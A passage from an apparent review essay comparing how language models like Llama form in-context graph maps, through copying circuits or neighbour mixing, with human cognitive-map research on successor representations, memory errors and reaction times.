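By the theorem, the high-frequency part of the vectors shrinks to zero relative to the low-frequency part as the text and then the number of layers grow without limit. The ring of six shows why repetition has this effect. Each round of neighbour mixing multiplies the hexagon pattern by 1½ and the frequency-2 pattern by ½. In the table of similarities, the frequency-2 pattern has 11% of the hexagon's weight after one round, 1.2% after two and about 0.015% after four.

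This gives energy a different role from the one Park and colleagues propose. Yang and colleagues point out that giving every word the same vector is an easy way to reach zero energy, so a model that minimised energy should end up doing that. When they measured the energy across Llama's layers, the total fell while the part belonging to the lowest patterns grew. On their account, energy falls because of averaging, and the fall does not explain anything by itself.

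The theory also gives a reason why the map depends on prompt length. The averages draw on the whole text and become more accurate as it grows. Making the text four times as long halves the largest difference the theorem allows. But this is only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict when the grid will appear or explain why accuracy starts to rise faster at a particular length.

Yang and colleagues assume the attention patterns rather than derive them, and leave it to future work to show why training would produce them. Their main proof also leaves out residual connections and requires that the MLPs don't amplify high-frequency patterns faster than attention shrinks them. The theorem therefore applies to Llama only if its attention behaves as assumed, and the 70% figure is the main evidence that it does.

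Arditi's results don't fit those assumptions well. The proof requires attention to be spread over all of a word's neighbours in proportion to how often they appear. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on one word, so the theorem doesn't cover the heads whose removal destroys the grid. The theorem also implies that all occurrences of "math" should end up in the same place, but in Arditi's plot they were still clustered by preceding word after more than 1,200 tokens. The two accounts agree better about averages, because over many occurrences of a word, a previous-token head also blends in all its neighbours. A theory of the averages alone might cover both kinds of attention.

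The test with 1% random jumps doesn't help us choose between the accounts, because a copying circuit would also give little weight to a step that happened once by accident.

### Why the edge of the grid is squeezed

Yang and colleagues attribute the squeezed edge of Llama's grid to attention, which favours frequent neighbours. In their theory, the strength of a link on the 4×4 grid is the product of the number of neighbours each of its two words has, so a link between two middle words has a strength of 4 × 4 = 16 and a link between a corner word and an edge word has a strength of 2 × 3 = 6.

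However, their own averaging rule seems to predict less squeezing, not more. A row of four words is the easiest case to check. We look for the smooth pattern that keeps its shape when each word's number is replaced by the average of its neighbours' numbers:

| How the average weights the neighbours | Positions of the four words | Middle gap ÷ end gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1, ½, −½, −1 | 2 |
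| By frequency | 1, ⅓, −⅓, −1 | 1 |

With frequency weights, the row is evenly spaced. On the 4×4 grid, the middle gap is about 1.6 times the end gap with equal weights and about 1.3 times with frequency weights.

The published drawing looks much more squeezed because it shows the eigenvectors of a rescaled matrix. In those eigenvectors, each word's number is multiplied by the square root of the total strength of its links. This factor is larger in the middle of the grid, so it pushes the middle words outwards. The theorem, as stated, applies to word vectors multiplied by the same factor, so we have to divide by it to get the vectors used in PCA. The squeeze in Llama's map therefore fits equal weights better, which previous-token heads produce on average.

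### Two graphs in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?*, by Katharine Kowalyshyn, Timothy Duggan and colleagues, challenges the copying explanation most directly. They gave Llama prompts that switched between a grid and a ring, and argue from the results that the model inferred each graph's structure.

Part of the researchers' case is about how fast Llama learns different graphs. They fitted its accuracy with an S-shaped curve in which a graph starts with a low probability that rises with evidence. They let the starting probability fall with the length of the graph's description, at 4 bits per link, which gives 96 bits for the 24-link grid and 64 for the 16-link ring. The fit gave the grid the lower starting probability, and Llama did learn the ring faster. The researchers argue that induction heads wouldn't show this difference, because they collect transitions in the same way on any graph.

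The heads may work the same way on both graphs, but the walk returns to the same word after two steps half the time on the ring and only a third of the time on the grid. Early in the prompt, a copying circuit therefore has more earlier appearances of words to draw on with the ring. So copying also predicts that the denser graph needs more context, without assuming any preference for simple structures.

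The experiment also uses only two graphs, so anything that slows learning on the grid will look like a penalty for complexity. In one condition, the fitted value for initial doubt reached the limit the researchers had set, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the estimated penalty. A better test would use graphs with different numbers of links but the same chance of a quick return.

Energy rose slightly as the model learned the ring. This doesn't support the inference account either, because Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat lower energy as the sign that a model has learned the graph. They still describe the geometry and the behaviour as changing together.

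Their strongest evidence is that the model's vectors contain both the grid and the ring, each in its own set of principal components. They say an induction circuit would blend the transitions from both graphs into one muddled map. That seems reasonable, but neighbour mixing can produce two separate maps from blended transitions.

Take seven words in a list that wraps around at the end. One ring links each word to the next word in the list, and another links it to the word two places on. A prompt switches between the rings, so on average each word picks up a blend of four neighbours, two from each ring. Applying one round of neighbour mixing to random vectors gives these weights:

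| Pair of components | What it draws | Weight of each component |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | The first ring | 1.44 |
| Third and fourth | The second ring | 0.74 |
| Fifth and sixth | Neither ring | 0.19 |

Each ring gets its own pair of components, even though the mixing didn't separate them. A pattern that changes gradually around one ring changes irregularly around the other, so PCA can separate the two layouts. With the actual grid and ring of 16 words, the separation would probably be less clean, because their smooth patterns may partly overlap. Still, seeing both graphs in separate components doesn't rule out neighbour mixing.

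A preference for the graph the model is currently reading would be harder to explain by copying, because a circuit that uses only the current word would recall neighbours from both graphs, in proportion to how often each had followed that word. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a circuit can do better if several heads copy in the last few words instead of a single word, since it then gives more weight to earlier passages that match more of the recent text. Two words in a row are often enough to identify the graph, because most links belong to only one graph. A circuit like this could follow the switches between graphs without representing either one as a whole.

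If removing the previous-token heads while the model reads these mixed prompts made both layouts disappear, neighbour mixing would be the better explanation for them. Kowalyshyn and colleagues list removing individual heads among their next steps.

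## How people could build the map, and a graph that separates this from copying

An induction circuit retrieves only single steps, whereas the map in people's brains also reflects longer routes. Two theories explain how someone who sees only one step at a time could form such a map.

### Learning from prediction errors

People could learn the successor representation M, the table of discounted expected future visits, by correcting it a little at every step. When picture i gives way to picture k, the standard learning rule changes i's entry for every picture j:

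M(i, j) ← M(i, j) + α[1(i = j) + γM(k, j) − M(i, j)]

Here γ is the discount, α is a small learning rate, and 1(i = j) is 1 when i and j are the same picture and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person expected from i and what they should have expected given that k came next.

Suppose someone expects 0.4 future visits to "fish" from "shoe" but none from "lamp". With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, one step from "lamp" to "shoe" raises the entry for "lamp" and "fish" to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036, although "fish" never directly follows "lamp". The errors average zero only when M = I + γTM, whose solution is the successor representation.

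A sum of this type best fit Garvert and colleagues' data, but their scans show the finished map, not how people learned it.

### Crediting the wrong picture

Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, propose that people are only trying to learn which picture follows which. Each time a picture appears, the person adds one to a tally for the picture before it. Sometimes they misremember and credit a picture from further back. The probability of going Δt steps too far back is

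P(Δt) = (1 − e^(−β)) e^(−βΔt)

where β is the precision of memory. Lynn and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the brain balances accuracy against the cost of precise memories. With a β of 0.30, a person credits the right picture 26% of the time, the one before it 19% of the time, and the one before that 14% of the time. After a long random walk, their estimate of the transition matrix is

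T̂ = (1 − e^(−β)) T (I − e^(−β)T)⁻¹

This is a weighted average of T, T², T³ and so on. If γ = e^(−β), it equals (1 − γ)(M − I)/γ, so for any two different pictures it is the successor representation times a constant. Lynn and colleagues point out that a person who plans several steps ahead would end up with the same map as a person who tries to predict one step but misremembers.

To test memory directly, they therefore showed 150 people a series of letters and asked whether each one matched the letter one, two or three places earlier. For every "yes", they measured how far the current letter's last real appearance was from the position in question. Longer distances were exponentially less common, with a β of 0.32. That is close to the average of 0.30 from reaction times, but the task itself produces part of the pattern, because with only five letters even random answers would give an exponential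 curve with a β of about 0.22. Individual differences are better evidence, because people with a higher β in one task tended to have a higher β in the other. But the correlation was only 0.28 (p = 0.047), so memory errors are a plausible but unestablished source of the map.

The two theories would be easier to tell apart if people saw random pairs of neighbours, like those Park and colleagues used for their ring. Pictures from earlier pairs would then be unrelated to the current one, so associating them with it would only add noise. Prediction-error learning would still connect "lamp" to "fish", because it uses what the person already expects to follow "shoe".

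### Fifteen nodes and equal chances

To find out whether a learner uses more than single steps, we need a graph on which all single steps are equally likely. *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) used one with 15 nodes in three clusters of five. Each cluster has three inner nodes, which link to every other node in the cluster, and two boundary nodes. Each boundary node links to the three inner nodes and to a boundary node in a different cluster, but not to the other boundary node in its own cluster. Every node therefore has four neighbours, and a random walk moves to each with probability 1/4.

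Someone who counted single steps perfectly would be equally ready for all four, but their two-step probabilities differ. There are 16 equally likely two-step walks from any node, and the number that end at a given other node equals the number of neighbours the two nodes share. The last column shows the estimate of a person with a β of 0.30, the average Lynn and colleagues found.

| Pair of nodes | One step | Two steps | Blurred estimate |
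|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner nodes in one cluster | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0.183 |
| An inner node and a boundary node in one cluster | 1/4 | 2/16 | 0.163 |
| Linked boundary nodes in different clusters | 1/4 | 0 | 0.106 |
| The two boundary nodes in one cluster | 0 | 3/16 | 0.095 |

At a boundary node, this person expects each possible step within the cluster about 1.5 times as strongly as the step to the next cluster. They also expect the cluster's other boundary node, which can't come next, almost as strongly as the actual neighbour across the boundary.

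After long training, Schapiro and colleagues' participants could divide the stream of pictures into its clusters. Ezzyat and Clements (2024), in *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, found the same in 34 people on a graph with clusters, but their participants also marked breaks at steps they had never seen. People can therefore mark a break just because a step is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the breaks between learned clusters, though, because a random walk crosses each link between clusters as often as any other link.

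### People slow down at the boundaries

Researchers can use reaction times to measure what people expect without asking them. In Kahn, Karuza and colleagues (2017), *Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences*, participants saw five squares, with one or two highlighted, and pressed the matching keys. The 15 possible combinations were the nodes of the graph. The 30 people who saw a random walk on the clustered graph were 63.6 ms slower when the walk crossed into a new cluster (95% confidence interval 29 to 98 ms).

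Lynn and colleagues used the same task with 173 people, who were 35 ms slower and made more mistakes at crossings. The 72 people who saw both the clustered graph and a 3×5 grid with joined edges were 23 ms slower on the grid, even though every step on both graphs has probability 1/4. The blurred estimate predicts this difference too, because linked nodes on the grid share at most one neighbour.

The theory did not fit everyone. Of 358 response sequences, 40 looked most like perfect counting of single steps and 73 showed no sign of the graph. The average β of 0.30 comes from the other 245.

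### Was the picture simply less recent?

People respond faster to something they have just seen. A random walk tends to stay inside a cluster for a while, so the first picture from a new cluster is usually one they haven't seen recently. Karuza, Kahn and colleagues (2017) report in *Process reveals structure* that Schapiro and colleagues had seen a similar slowing in their own data and attributed it to this recency effect.

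Lynn and colleagues corrected for how recently each picture had appeared, but remembering recent steps can also make people expect some steps more than others. If the walk returns to a boundary node three steps after leaving it, its first step must have been into the cluster, because the chance of getting back in two more steps is 2/16 from an inner node and 0 from the node across the boundary. A person who counts only single steps, but remembers recent ones best, would therefore also expect to stay in the cluster. Lynn and colleagues argue that forgetting only adds noise, but they assume that people forget old and recent steps equally often.

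A better control is a Hamiltonian walk, which visits all 15 nodes once before repeating any. Three studies used such walks, with different results:

| Study | People | What they saw | Slowing at boundaries in Hamiltonian walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn and colleagues | 120 | 700 random steps, then short Hamiltonian stretches between random ones | 36 ms (p = 0.010) |
| Kahn and colleagues | 59 | 1,500 random steps, then 500 Hamiltonian ones | 7 ms (p = 0.49) |
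| Karuza and colleagues | 20 | Hamiltonian walks only | No significant slowing |

Karuza and colleagues had participants judge whether abstract images were rotated. Two other groups of 20 did slow down at boundaries. One saw a random walk, and the other saw walks that used every link once before repeating any.

The two null results are less damaging than they look, because a Hamiltonian walk changes the single-step probabilities. It has to leave a cluster once it has visited all five nodes, so a step from a boundary node crosses to another cluster about half the time instead of a quarter. Someone who saw only such walks would learn to expect crossings, which could cancel any slowing caused by the clusters. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, 500 Hamiltonian steps may have been enough for people to learn these probabilities. The slowing that Lynn and colleagues measured also faded as people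 saw more Hamiltonian stretches (p = 0.024).

The cleanest result comes from Lynn and colleagues' short stretches. People were 28 ms slower at boundaries (p = 0.043), even when the analysis left out everything before the first crossing in each stretch to remove the influence of the preceding random walk. This is weak evidence that people knew more than single steps. In the same stretches, a model that counted only single steps also predicted reaction times slightly better than the memory-error model, after a penalty for its extra parameter.

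Lynn and colleagues also showed 78 people a walk on a ring of 15 nodes, each linked to the nearest two on either side, and occasionally inserted a jump that the graph doesn't allow. Jumps of two links slowed people by 38 ms, and jumps of three or four links by 63 ms. Someone who counted single steps would find all these jumps equally new. But the difference between short and long jumps was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how often the picture had appeared in the previous ten trials.

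### Seeing the clusters isn't enough

If Llama read a walk on the 15-node graph, a plot of its vectors would probably show three clusters even if the model used only single steps. One round of neighbour mixing, applied to random vectors, gives these similarities:

| Pair of nodes | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two inner nodes in one cluster | 0.55 |
| An inner node and a boundary node in one cluster | 0.50 |
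| Linked boundary nodes in different clusters | 0.40 |
| The two boundary nodes in one cluster | 0.15 |

The average is 0.48 within a cluster and 0.03 between clusters, and the first two principal components would show three separate clumps. If attention heads wrote their copies in directions unrelated to the words' own vectors, that would ruin the map of a ring of six, but the clusters would remain because nodes in a cluster share neighbours and would still receive similar copies.

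Brain scans that show similar activity for pictures in one cluster also don't prove that the brain learned anything beyond single steps, because the longer-range structure can arise during recall. Haga and Fukai (2021), in *Multiscale representations of community structures in attractor neural networks*, simulated a network of 10,000 units that stored a random pattern for each node and linked the patterns only by single-step probabilities. They activated one pattern and let the network settle. With strong inhibition across the whole network, it recalled only that pattern. When inhibition acted mainly within each stored pattern, activity spread over the entire cluster.

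This simulation also closely parallels Park and colleagues' proposal about Llama. Haga and Fukai prove that the network lowers an energy as it settles, and that one part of this energy is the graph's Dirichlet energy. The resulting activity is largely a combination of low Laplacian eigenvectors. The simulation shows that a brain-like circuit could minimise energy in this way, but not that people's brains do.

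### What to measure in a language model

No one appears to have published a test of a language model on the 15-node graph. Park and colleagues didn't use this graph, and their usual score wouldn't be enough for such a test because it doesn't show how the model divides its probability among the valid next words. The test would need to measure the probability of each neighbour separately when the walk is at a boundary word.

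A circuit that copies single steps and treats all earlier text alike should on average give the same probability to all four neighbours of a boundary word. A model with people's average blur would instead give 0.163 to each inner neighbour and 0.106 to the one across the boundary. Researchers would need to average over many prompts, because any one prompt will be uneven by chance. In a walk of 1,500 words, a boundary word appears about 100 times, and each neighbour follows it about 25 times, give or take 4.

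The results on the 4×4 grid already suggest that Llama has much less blur than this. An even number of steps on a grid never leads to a neighbour. With a β of 0.30, even numbers of steps account for 43% of the blurred estimate, so the score could never exceed 0.57. Llama reached about 0.90, which requires a β of at least 2.2. With that little blur, it would favour an inner neighbour over the one across the boundary by only about 6%. Llama's predictions are therefore much closer to single-step copying than are the expectations that Lynn and colleagues inferred from people's reaction times. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because people might do better if they had to name the next picture than their reaction times suggest.

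Even a larger gap wouldn't prove that Llama uses a map. If a previous-token head also copied a little from two tokens back, an induction head would start to predict words two steps away. This is the memory error that Lynn and colleagues describe, produced by attention. A head that favoured recent text would also create a gap, for the same reason that recent memory can in people. Presenting the graph as random pairs of neighbours would remove both explanations. If the model still preferred inner neighbours, it would have to be combining links it had seen separately.

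Equal probabilities wouldn't rule out a map either, because a model that had inferred the whole graph would give each neighbour a probability of 1/4. *Belief or Circuitry?* concludes that Llama infers structure and copies at the same time. Researchers could test for inference on this graph by measuring the probabilities the model gives, early in the prompt, to links that haven't appeared yet. A model that represents the clusters should give a missing link inside a cluster a higher probability than a link to a distant cluster, while a circuit that only copies single steps would not favour either.

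## Whether the geometry guides prediction and inference

Researchers can find a map in a system's internal activity even if the system doesn't use it. Suppose a model's vectors for "lamp", "shoe" and "fish" lie along a line in the right order, so that researchers can read the order out. If moving the vector for "lamp" along the line changes which word the model predicts next, the order also affects its predictions. If the model can name the word two links from "lamp", it can use the order for more than continuing the walk.

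In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Michael Lepori, Tal Linzen and colleagues call a representation inert in a given situation if researchers can read it out but it doesn't affect the response. They call it flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in situations unlike the one that produced it. The same representation could therefore help a model continue a walk but be inert when someone asks about the walk afterwards.

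### Moving a word to another place on the map

Park and colleagues tested whether the map affects the next prediction by changing the vector for the last word of a prompt while the model was running. They set the vector's first two principal components to the average for another word and left the rest alone. If the walk ended at "apple" and they moved "apple" to the position of "sand", a model that relies on the map should predict neighbours of "sand".

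They used 1,000 random prompts and moved the last word to every other place on the graph. The table shows how often the model's top guess was a valid neighbour of the new place.

| Change to the last word's vector | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

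The scores without any change aren't zero because different words can share neighbours. On the grid, if a model predicted perfectly for the original word, its predictions would also be correct for the new place about 14% of the time.

Changing the vectors along two directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions was enough to redirect most of the top guesses on the ring and the grid. This is good evidence that these directions affect the prediction, and Park and colleagues claim only that they have some causal role. It is weaker evidence that the model looks up neighbours on a map. Near the output, the vector at the last position already contains the model's next prediction, so the average vector for "sand" partly encodes the neighbours of "sand". Copying part of that average into the vector for "apple" could transfer a finished prediction. The same change in an early layer would be more informative,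 because the model would still have to work out the neighbours.

### Deleting the map

Ransome tried deleting the map instead. The map's plane had varied slightly across the ten runs with a fixed layout, so Ransome combined the ten planes and found three directions that captured 93.3% of their variation. Deleting these directions from Llama's vectors while it read ten 1,500-word walks on the same grid lowered the average probability of a valid next word from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%.

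The map's directions matter, but without them Llama kept about 72% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 18.8%.

Three random directions are a weak control, though. On average they contain only 0.07% of the squared length of a vector with 4,096 dimensions. The map's directions probably contain far more. If they are blends of 16 unrelated word vectors, as in Arditi's simulation of neighbour mixing, three of them contain on average 3/16, or 19%, of the squared length of each word's original vector. Deleting them would then make the words harder to tell apart. A copying circuit has to recognise the current word, so the deletion would impair it even if it never used the map. A fairer control would delete three directions along which the word vectors vary as much, but which are unrelated to the grid.

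Ransome also combined this deletion with the removal of attention heads. The score was 28% without the top 32 previous-token heads, and deleting the map's directions as well lowered it to 20%. The losses also added up when Ransome removed only the top two heads. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the heads help, though not all of it, and that something besides those two heads helps build the geometry.

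That may be right, but the result with 32 heads also fits the worry about the control. Arditi found that the grid breaks up without these heads, so little of it should have been left to delete. The further loss suggests that the three directions contain something else the model needs, possibly the identities of the words.

### Transplanting a vector from another walk

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with a 1,400-word walk on a grid and another on a ring, both ending at the same word. They copied the vector for that last word from the grid prompt into the ring prompt at the same layer. They then measured how far the model's preference moved from the word's neighbours on the ring to its neighbours on the grid, where 0 means no change and 1 means the preference matched the grid prompt's.

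| Layer | Shift towards the grid | Preference for grid links absent from the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The score at layer 16 is more informative than the near-perfect score at layer 30. After the last layer, the vector at the last position completely determines the prediction, so a transplant there would score exactly 1 whatever the model had learned. At layer 16, about halfway through the model, this one vector already accounts for more than half of the preference.

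The last column shows the researchers' test for copying, which covers only grid links that never appeared in the ring prompt. The transplant made the model favour these links in the later layers. The researchers take this as evidence that the model does more than repeat transitions from its prompt.

However, the vector came from a prompt that did contain those links. A walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times on average. By layer 26, a copying circuit in the grid prompt could already have written the neighbours into the vector, and the transplant would carry them along. Ruling this out would require omitting a link from the grid walk too and checking whether the transplanted vector still makes the model more likely to predict it.

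Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tried a less specific change, known as steering. They averaged the last word's vector over 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the average over 1,000 ring prompts, and added the difference to new ring prompts. Adding the difference at its original size moved the preference 9% of the way to the grid. Adding five times the difference moved it 45% of the way, while a random vector of the same length moved it 2%. Subtracting the difference moved the preference the other way.

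So a direction in the model separates grid prompts from ring prompts and affects the output. But it can't be a list of links, because the researchers added the same vector whatever the last word was. They also found it much harder to raise the scores of grid links that the ring prompt didn't contain.

Some of the effect could have a simpler explanation, which is that the vector only makes the model less certain. The measure is the average score of the grid's neighbours minus the average score of the ring's, so it also rises if the ring's neighbours just become less likely. Words usually have more neighbours on the grid than on the ring, so the model's predictions should be more spread out on the grid, as they would also be if the model were less certain.

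### Delaying the answer

In all these experiments, the model continues the walk. Lepori and colleagues changed the task to test whether the map is useful for anything else. For each of their four open models, they chose the prompt length that gave the best map.

Their smallest change was to delay the answer slightly. In one version, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the next token had to be the next word. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting markers separated it from the reply. The models usually gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second, and longer prompts didn't help. The map was about equally good in both, and if anything slightly better in the second.

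This is strong evidence that a readable map isn't enough for a correct answer. It is also what we would expect from an induction circuit, which searches for earlier occurrences of the current token. That search finds the neighbours of the walk's last word when that word is the current token, but not when the current token is a formatting marker.

The failure might therefore have little to do with the map. The task requires a model to identify the last word of the walk as well as use the links between words, and the markers may make that last word harder to identify. Researchers could check this by asking the model to repeat the last word. If it can do that but can't name a neighbour, the problem lies in using the links.

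### Applying a rule to the map

Lepori and colleagues' bigger change was to ask a new kind of question. After the walk, they listed pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "the second word is two places below the first", then gave a new word and asked for its partner. The prompt never stated the rule, so the model had to combine the examples with the layout of the graph.

When the rule is a single step, the answer is always a neighbour, so a model can score reasonably well without having learned the rule. The researchers calculated that picking a random neighbour would score 53.3% on a line of 16 words, 52.1% on a line of 25 words, 33.3% on the 4×4 grid and 31.2% on the 5×5 grid. The models generally did poorly. Their better results included about 40% on the 4×4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

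Even a score of 40% may not require a map. A model using the one-step rule could pick a random neighbour that no example had used as an answer. This would score about 59% with ten examples on the 4×4 grid.

The two-step rule has a similar shortcut. It maps the eight words in the top two rows to the eight words in the bottom two, so no word is both a question and an answer. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the new question uses another. That leaves three unused words, one of which is correct, so a model that guesses among them will be right a third of the time.

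The models could apply this type of rule. When a list of each word's coordinates replaced the walk, some models scored above 75% on the 4×4 grid. They had trouble using the layout from the walk to answer.

A possible reason is that the models' vectors for the same words reflected the graph less well in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because the preceding word in the walk is always a neighbour, while the word before the answer in an example of the two-step rule is two links away. A previous-token head therefore copies in information from a word that is not a neighbour, which weakens the map where the task requires it.

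### Models that reason in writing

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule questions to the two GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they too had trouble recovering the layout from the walk. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their scores, but they still made mistakes.

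These four models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so we can't infer from these scores what current models can do.

Higher scores from a newer reasoning model wouldn't show whether the geometry guides its answers. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the links and reconstruct the grid step by step, as a person would on paper. It could get every answer right this way without using the map in its vectors. Written reasoning also had inconsistent effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when the researchers limited its reasoning to 128 tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning.

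### Practice on other graphs

Models can improve on rules when they first see solved problems. Matsutani and colleagues tested nine models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, on a two-step rule. Before the real question, they put up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The fruits were in different places in each problem, so the model couldn't copy an earlier answer. Accuracy improved in all nine models.

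The solved problems moved the map of the final walk without making it clearer. But the words in the rule's examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map to be weak, came to reflect the graph better. In the middle and later layers, the model's attention also shifted from the examples towards the walk.

To test whether the map contributed to the answers, the researchers deleted it from the vectors for the walk. They trained a probe to find the directions that reveal the graph, deleted those directions at every layer, then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process 20 times. For comparison, they deleted the same number of unrelated directions and changed the vectors by the same overall amount, which makes this a better control than Ransome's.

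Deleting the graph directions hurt performance more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included solved problems. The solved problems therefore made a mostly unused map partly useful, without changing the model's weights. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can use such a map for something other than continuing the walk.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the graph directions may contain other information that the task needs, and the control doesn't rule this out. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. Solved problems on a different type of graph also helped, which suggests that the models partly learned what kind of question to expect.

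### What people keep when the order becomes random

Language models have trouble once the text stops following the graph. Garvert and colleagues put people in a similar situation by showing them the objects in random order during scanning. The rule examples in Lepori and colleagues' prompts are the closest counterpart for language models.

In the scanner, all 42 steps between objects were equally frequent, and only 14 of them matched a link. If the map came only from a trace of the previous picture, as neighbour mixing suggests for Llama, every object would pick up the same blend of all the others, and no map would appear. The map must therefore come from what people had stored the day before.

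The comparison with language models isn't exact, because the rule examples aren't in random order and the map in them is weaker but not necessarily absent. A closer match would be a long walk followed by a list of the same words in random order. Llama's map should disappear from the vectors for the list if it came only from the preceding word, but some of it should remain if attention also reached back to the walk, as Yang and colleagues assume.

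However, a map that persists when the order is random isn't necessarily useful. The people in the scanner didn't need the graph to spot the grey patch, and the graph had no detectable effect on their speed. The map may have been inert during the scan, by Lepori and colleagues' definition.

### A small effect on reaction times

Garvert and colleagues did find an effect on behaviour in a separate group of 26 people, who had the same training on the first day. On the second day, these participants saw the seven objects in random order and again judged whether each one was normal or mirrored. They responded faster when the previous object was close to the current one on the graph.

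In a regression with three measures of distance, only communicability predicted the reaction times (p = 0.01, against p = 0.69 for link distance and p = 0.40 for straight-line distance). Link distance added nothing detectable beyond communicability, but the measures overlap a lot, so link distance might still predict reaction times by itself.

So the learned relations affected what people did next, even though no real sequence was left to predict. This is a bit like Park and colleagues' result, in that the structure measurably affects the immediate response. But the researchers didn't change anyone's map. They also measured brain activity and the effect on reaction times in different people, so we don't know whether someone with a clearer map in the entorhinal cortex also shows a stronger effect. The same memory could produce both the map and the faster responses without the map causing those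 responses.

The effect wasn't useful to the participants either, because the graph had no bearing on which button was correct.

### Guessing links that nobody has shown

Mark and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use what they know about one graph to fill in missing parts of another. This is much closer to flexible use.

Sixty people took part over two days. On the first day, half learned two hexagonal grids and the other half learned two graphs made of tightly linked groups. On the second day, everyone learned a new hexagonal grid of 36 pictures. The researchers showed them neighbouring pictures in pairs, in random order, and never showed some of the pairs.

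The researchers then asked participants which of two pictures was closer to a target. In the important questions, both pictures were equally far from the target according to the links participants had seen. One was closer only if a missing link existed, so participants had to infer that link to answer correctly. They answered more than 200 distance questions without feedback.

People who had learned hexagonal grids the day before were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the others (one-tailed p = 0.016). A few people produced most of the difference, and some of them did far better than chance. So some people can infer missing links in this way, but most showed little sign of doing so.

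Mark and colleagues also gave the task to computer models. A plain successor representation did worse than chance because it contains only relations built from observed links. When the researchers rebuilt it from its seven most informative eigenvectors, it did better than chance, because these smooth patterns fill in small gaps. A spectral code can therefore help without earlier experience. If people relied on this code alone, both groups should have benefited, but those who had learned the grouped graphs scored exactly at chance.

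The result is easier to explain if people had learned something about hexagonal grids in general. Mark and colleagues propose that the brain stores each type of graph as a reusable set of patterns, which for hexagonal grids are eigenvectors of the transition matrix. Their model, which uses these patterns, could infer the missing links. But they say their experiments can't show whether people use such patterns, because other ways of storing general knowledge could produce the same answers.

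The solved problems in Matsutani and colleagues' prompts are rather like the first day of training in Mark and colleagues' experiment. The two groups in that experiment had the same amount of practice and differed only in the type of graph, so familiarity with the task can't explain the difference between them. To make the same argument for language models, researchers would need to compare how much the models gain from solved problems on the same type of graph and on a different type.

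### A habit that can look like a map

A second experiment tested navigation. Forty people learned a graph of tightly linked groups on the second day, and half of them had learned graphs of this type on the first day. They tried to reach a target in as few steps as possible, and at each step they chose between two pictures or asked for a new pair.

The people with relevant experience needed fewer steps. They also spent less time studying each pair while they learned the graph (p = 0.003), and more often chose pictures that connect one group to another (p = 0.03). Choosing these pictures is usually sensible, because a traveller can otherwise get stuck in a group. But they chose them more often even when doing so took them further from the target (p = 0.006).

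Someone reading distances off an accurate map wouldn't do that. These people seem to have learned a rule of thumb, "head for the exits", and applied it to a new graph. They still needed to know which pictures were exits, so they had learned something about the layout. But Mark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people transferred only the rule or also knowledge of the structure. So good performance on a new task isn't enough to show that people use a map, just as candidate elimination can make a language model look better than it is.

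### Brain signals that don't explain the behaviour

Mark and colleagues (2020) didn't measure brain activity, so their study can't connect these inferences to the entorhinal map. To make that connection, researchers need to measure both in the same people.

*A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* did so for a different task. People learned where targets were in one setting and could then work out where they were in another, even for targets they had never seen there. The researchers found the six-fold signal associated with grid cells in several brain regions. In the right parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, the signal rotated to match the new setting, as expected if people were using it to transfer what they had learned.

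But the signal wasn't correlated with how well people did, and it rotated too slowly to explain how quickly they adapted. Their behaviour was more closely related to signals in other regions, which represented the identity and location of the target. The task involved positions in space, so the result may not apply to Garvert and colleagues' graph of objects. It does show that people, like language models, can have a decodable map that fits the task and still use other representations to produce their answers.

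## Temporary activations, trained weights and lasting memory

Llama's grid exists only in its activations, the vectors it computes while reading, so it is gone in a new prompt that doesn't include the walk. Garvert and colleagues' participants still had a map the next day. A model also keeps what training stores in its weights, so the human experiments could be a precedent for what a model learns in training instead of what a prompt produces.

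### A map that emerged between two scans

Alon Baram, Mona Garvert and colleagues tracked people's maps over a longer period in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*. They asked whether the brain comes to store a graph's structure separately from the objects on it.

The researchers gave each of 23 people 17 objects, placed on a graph with 24 links. A second graph had the same shape, but they rearranged the objects so that the distance between two objects on one graph was unrelated to their distance on the other. A blue or red background showed which graph applied. Participants learned one graph on the first day and the other on the second, and practised both on the third.

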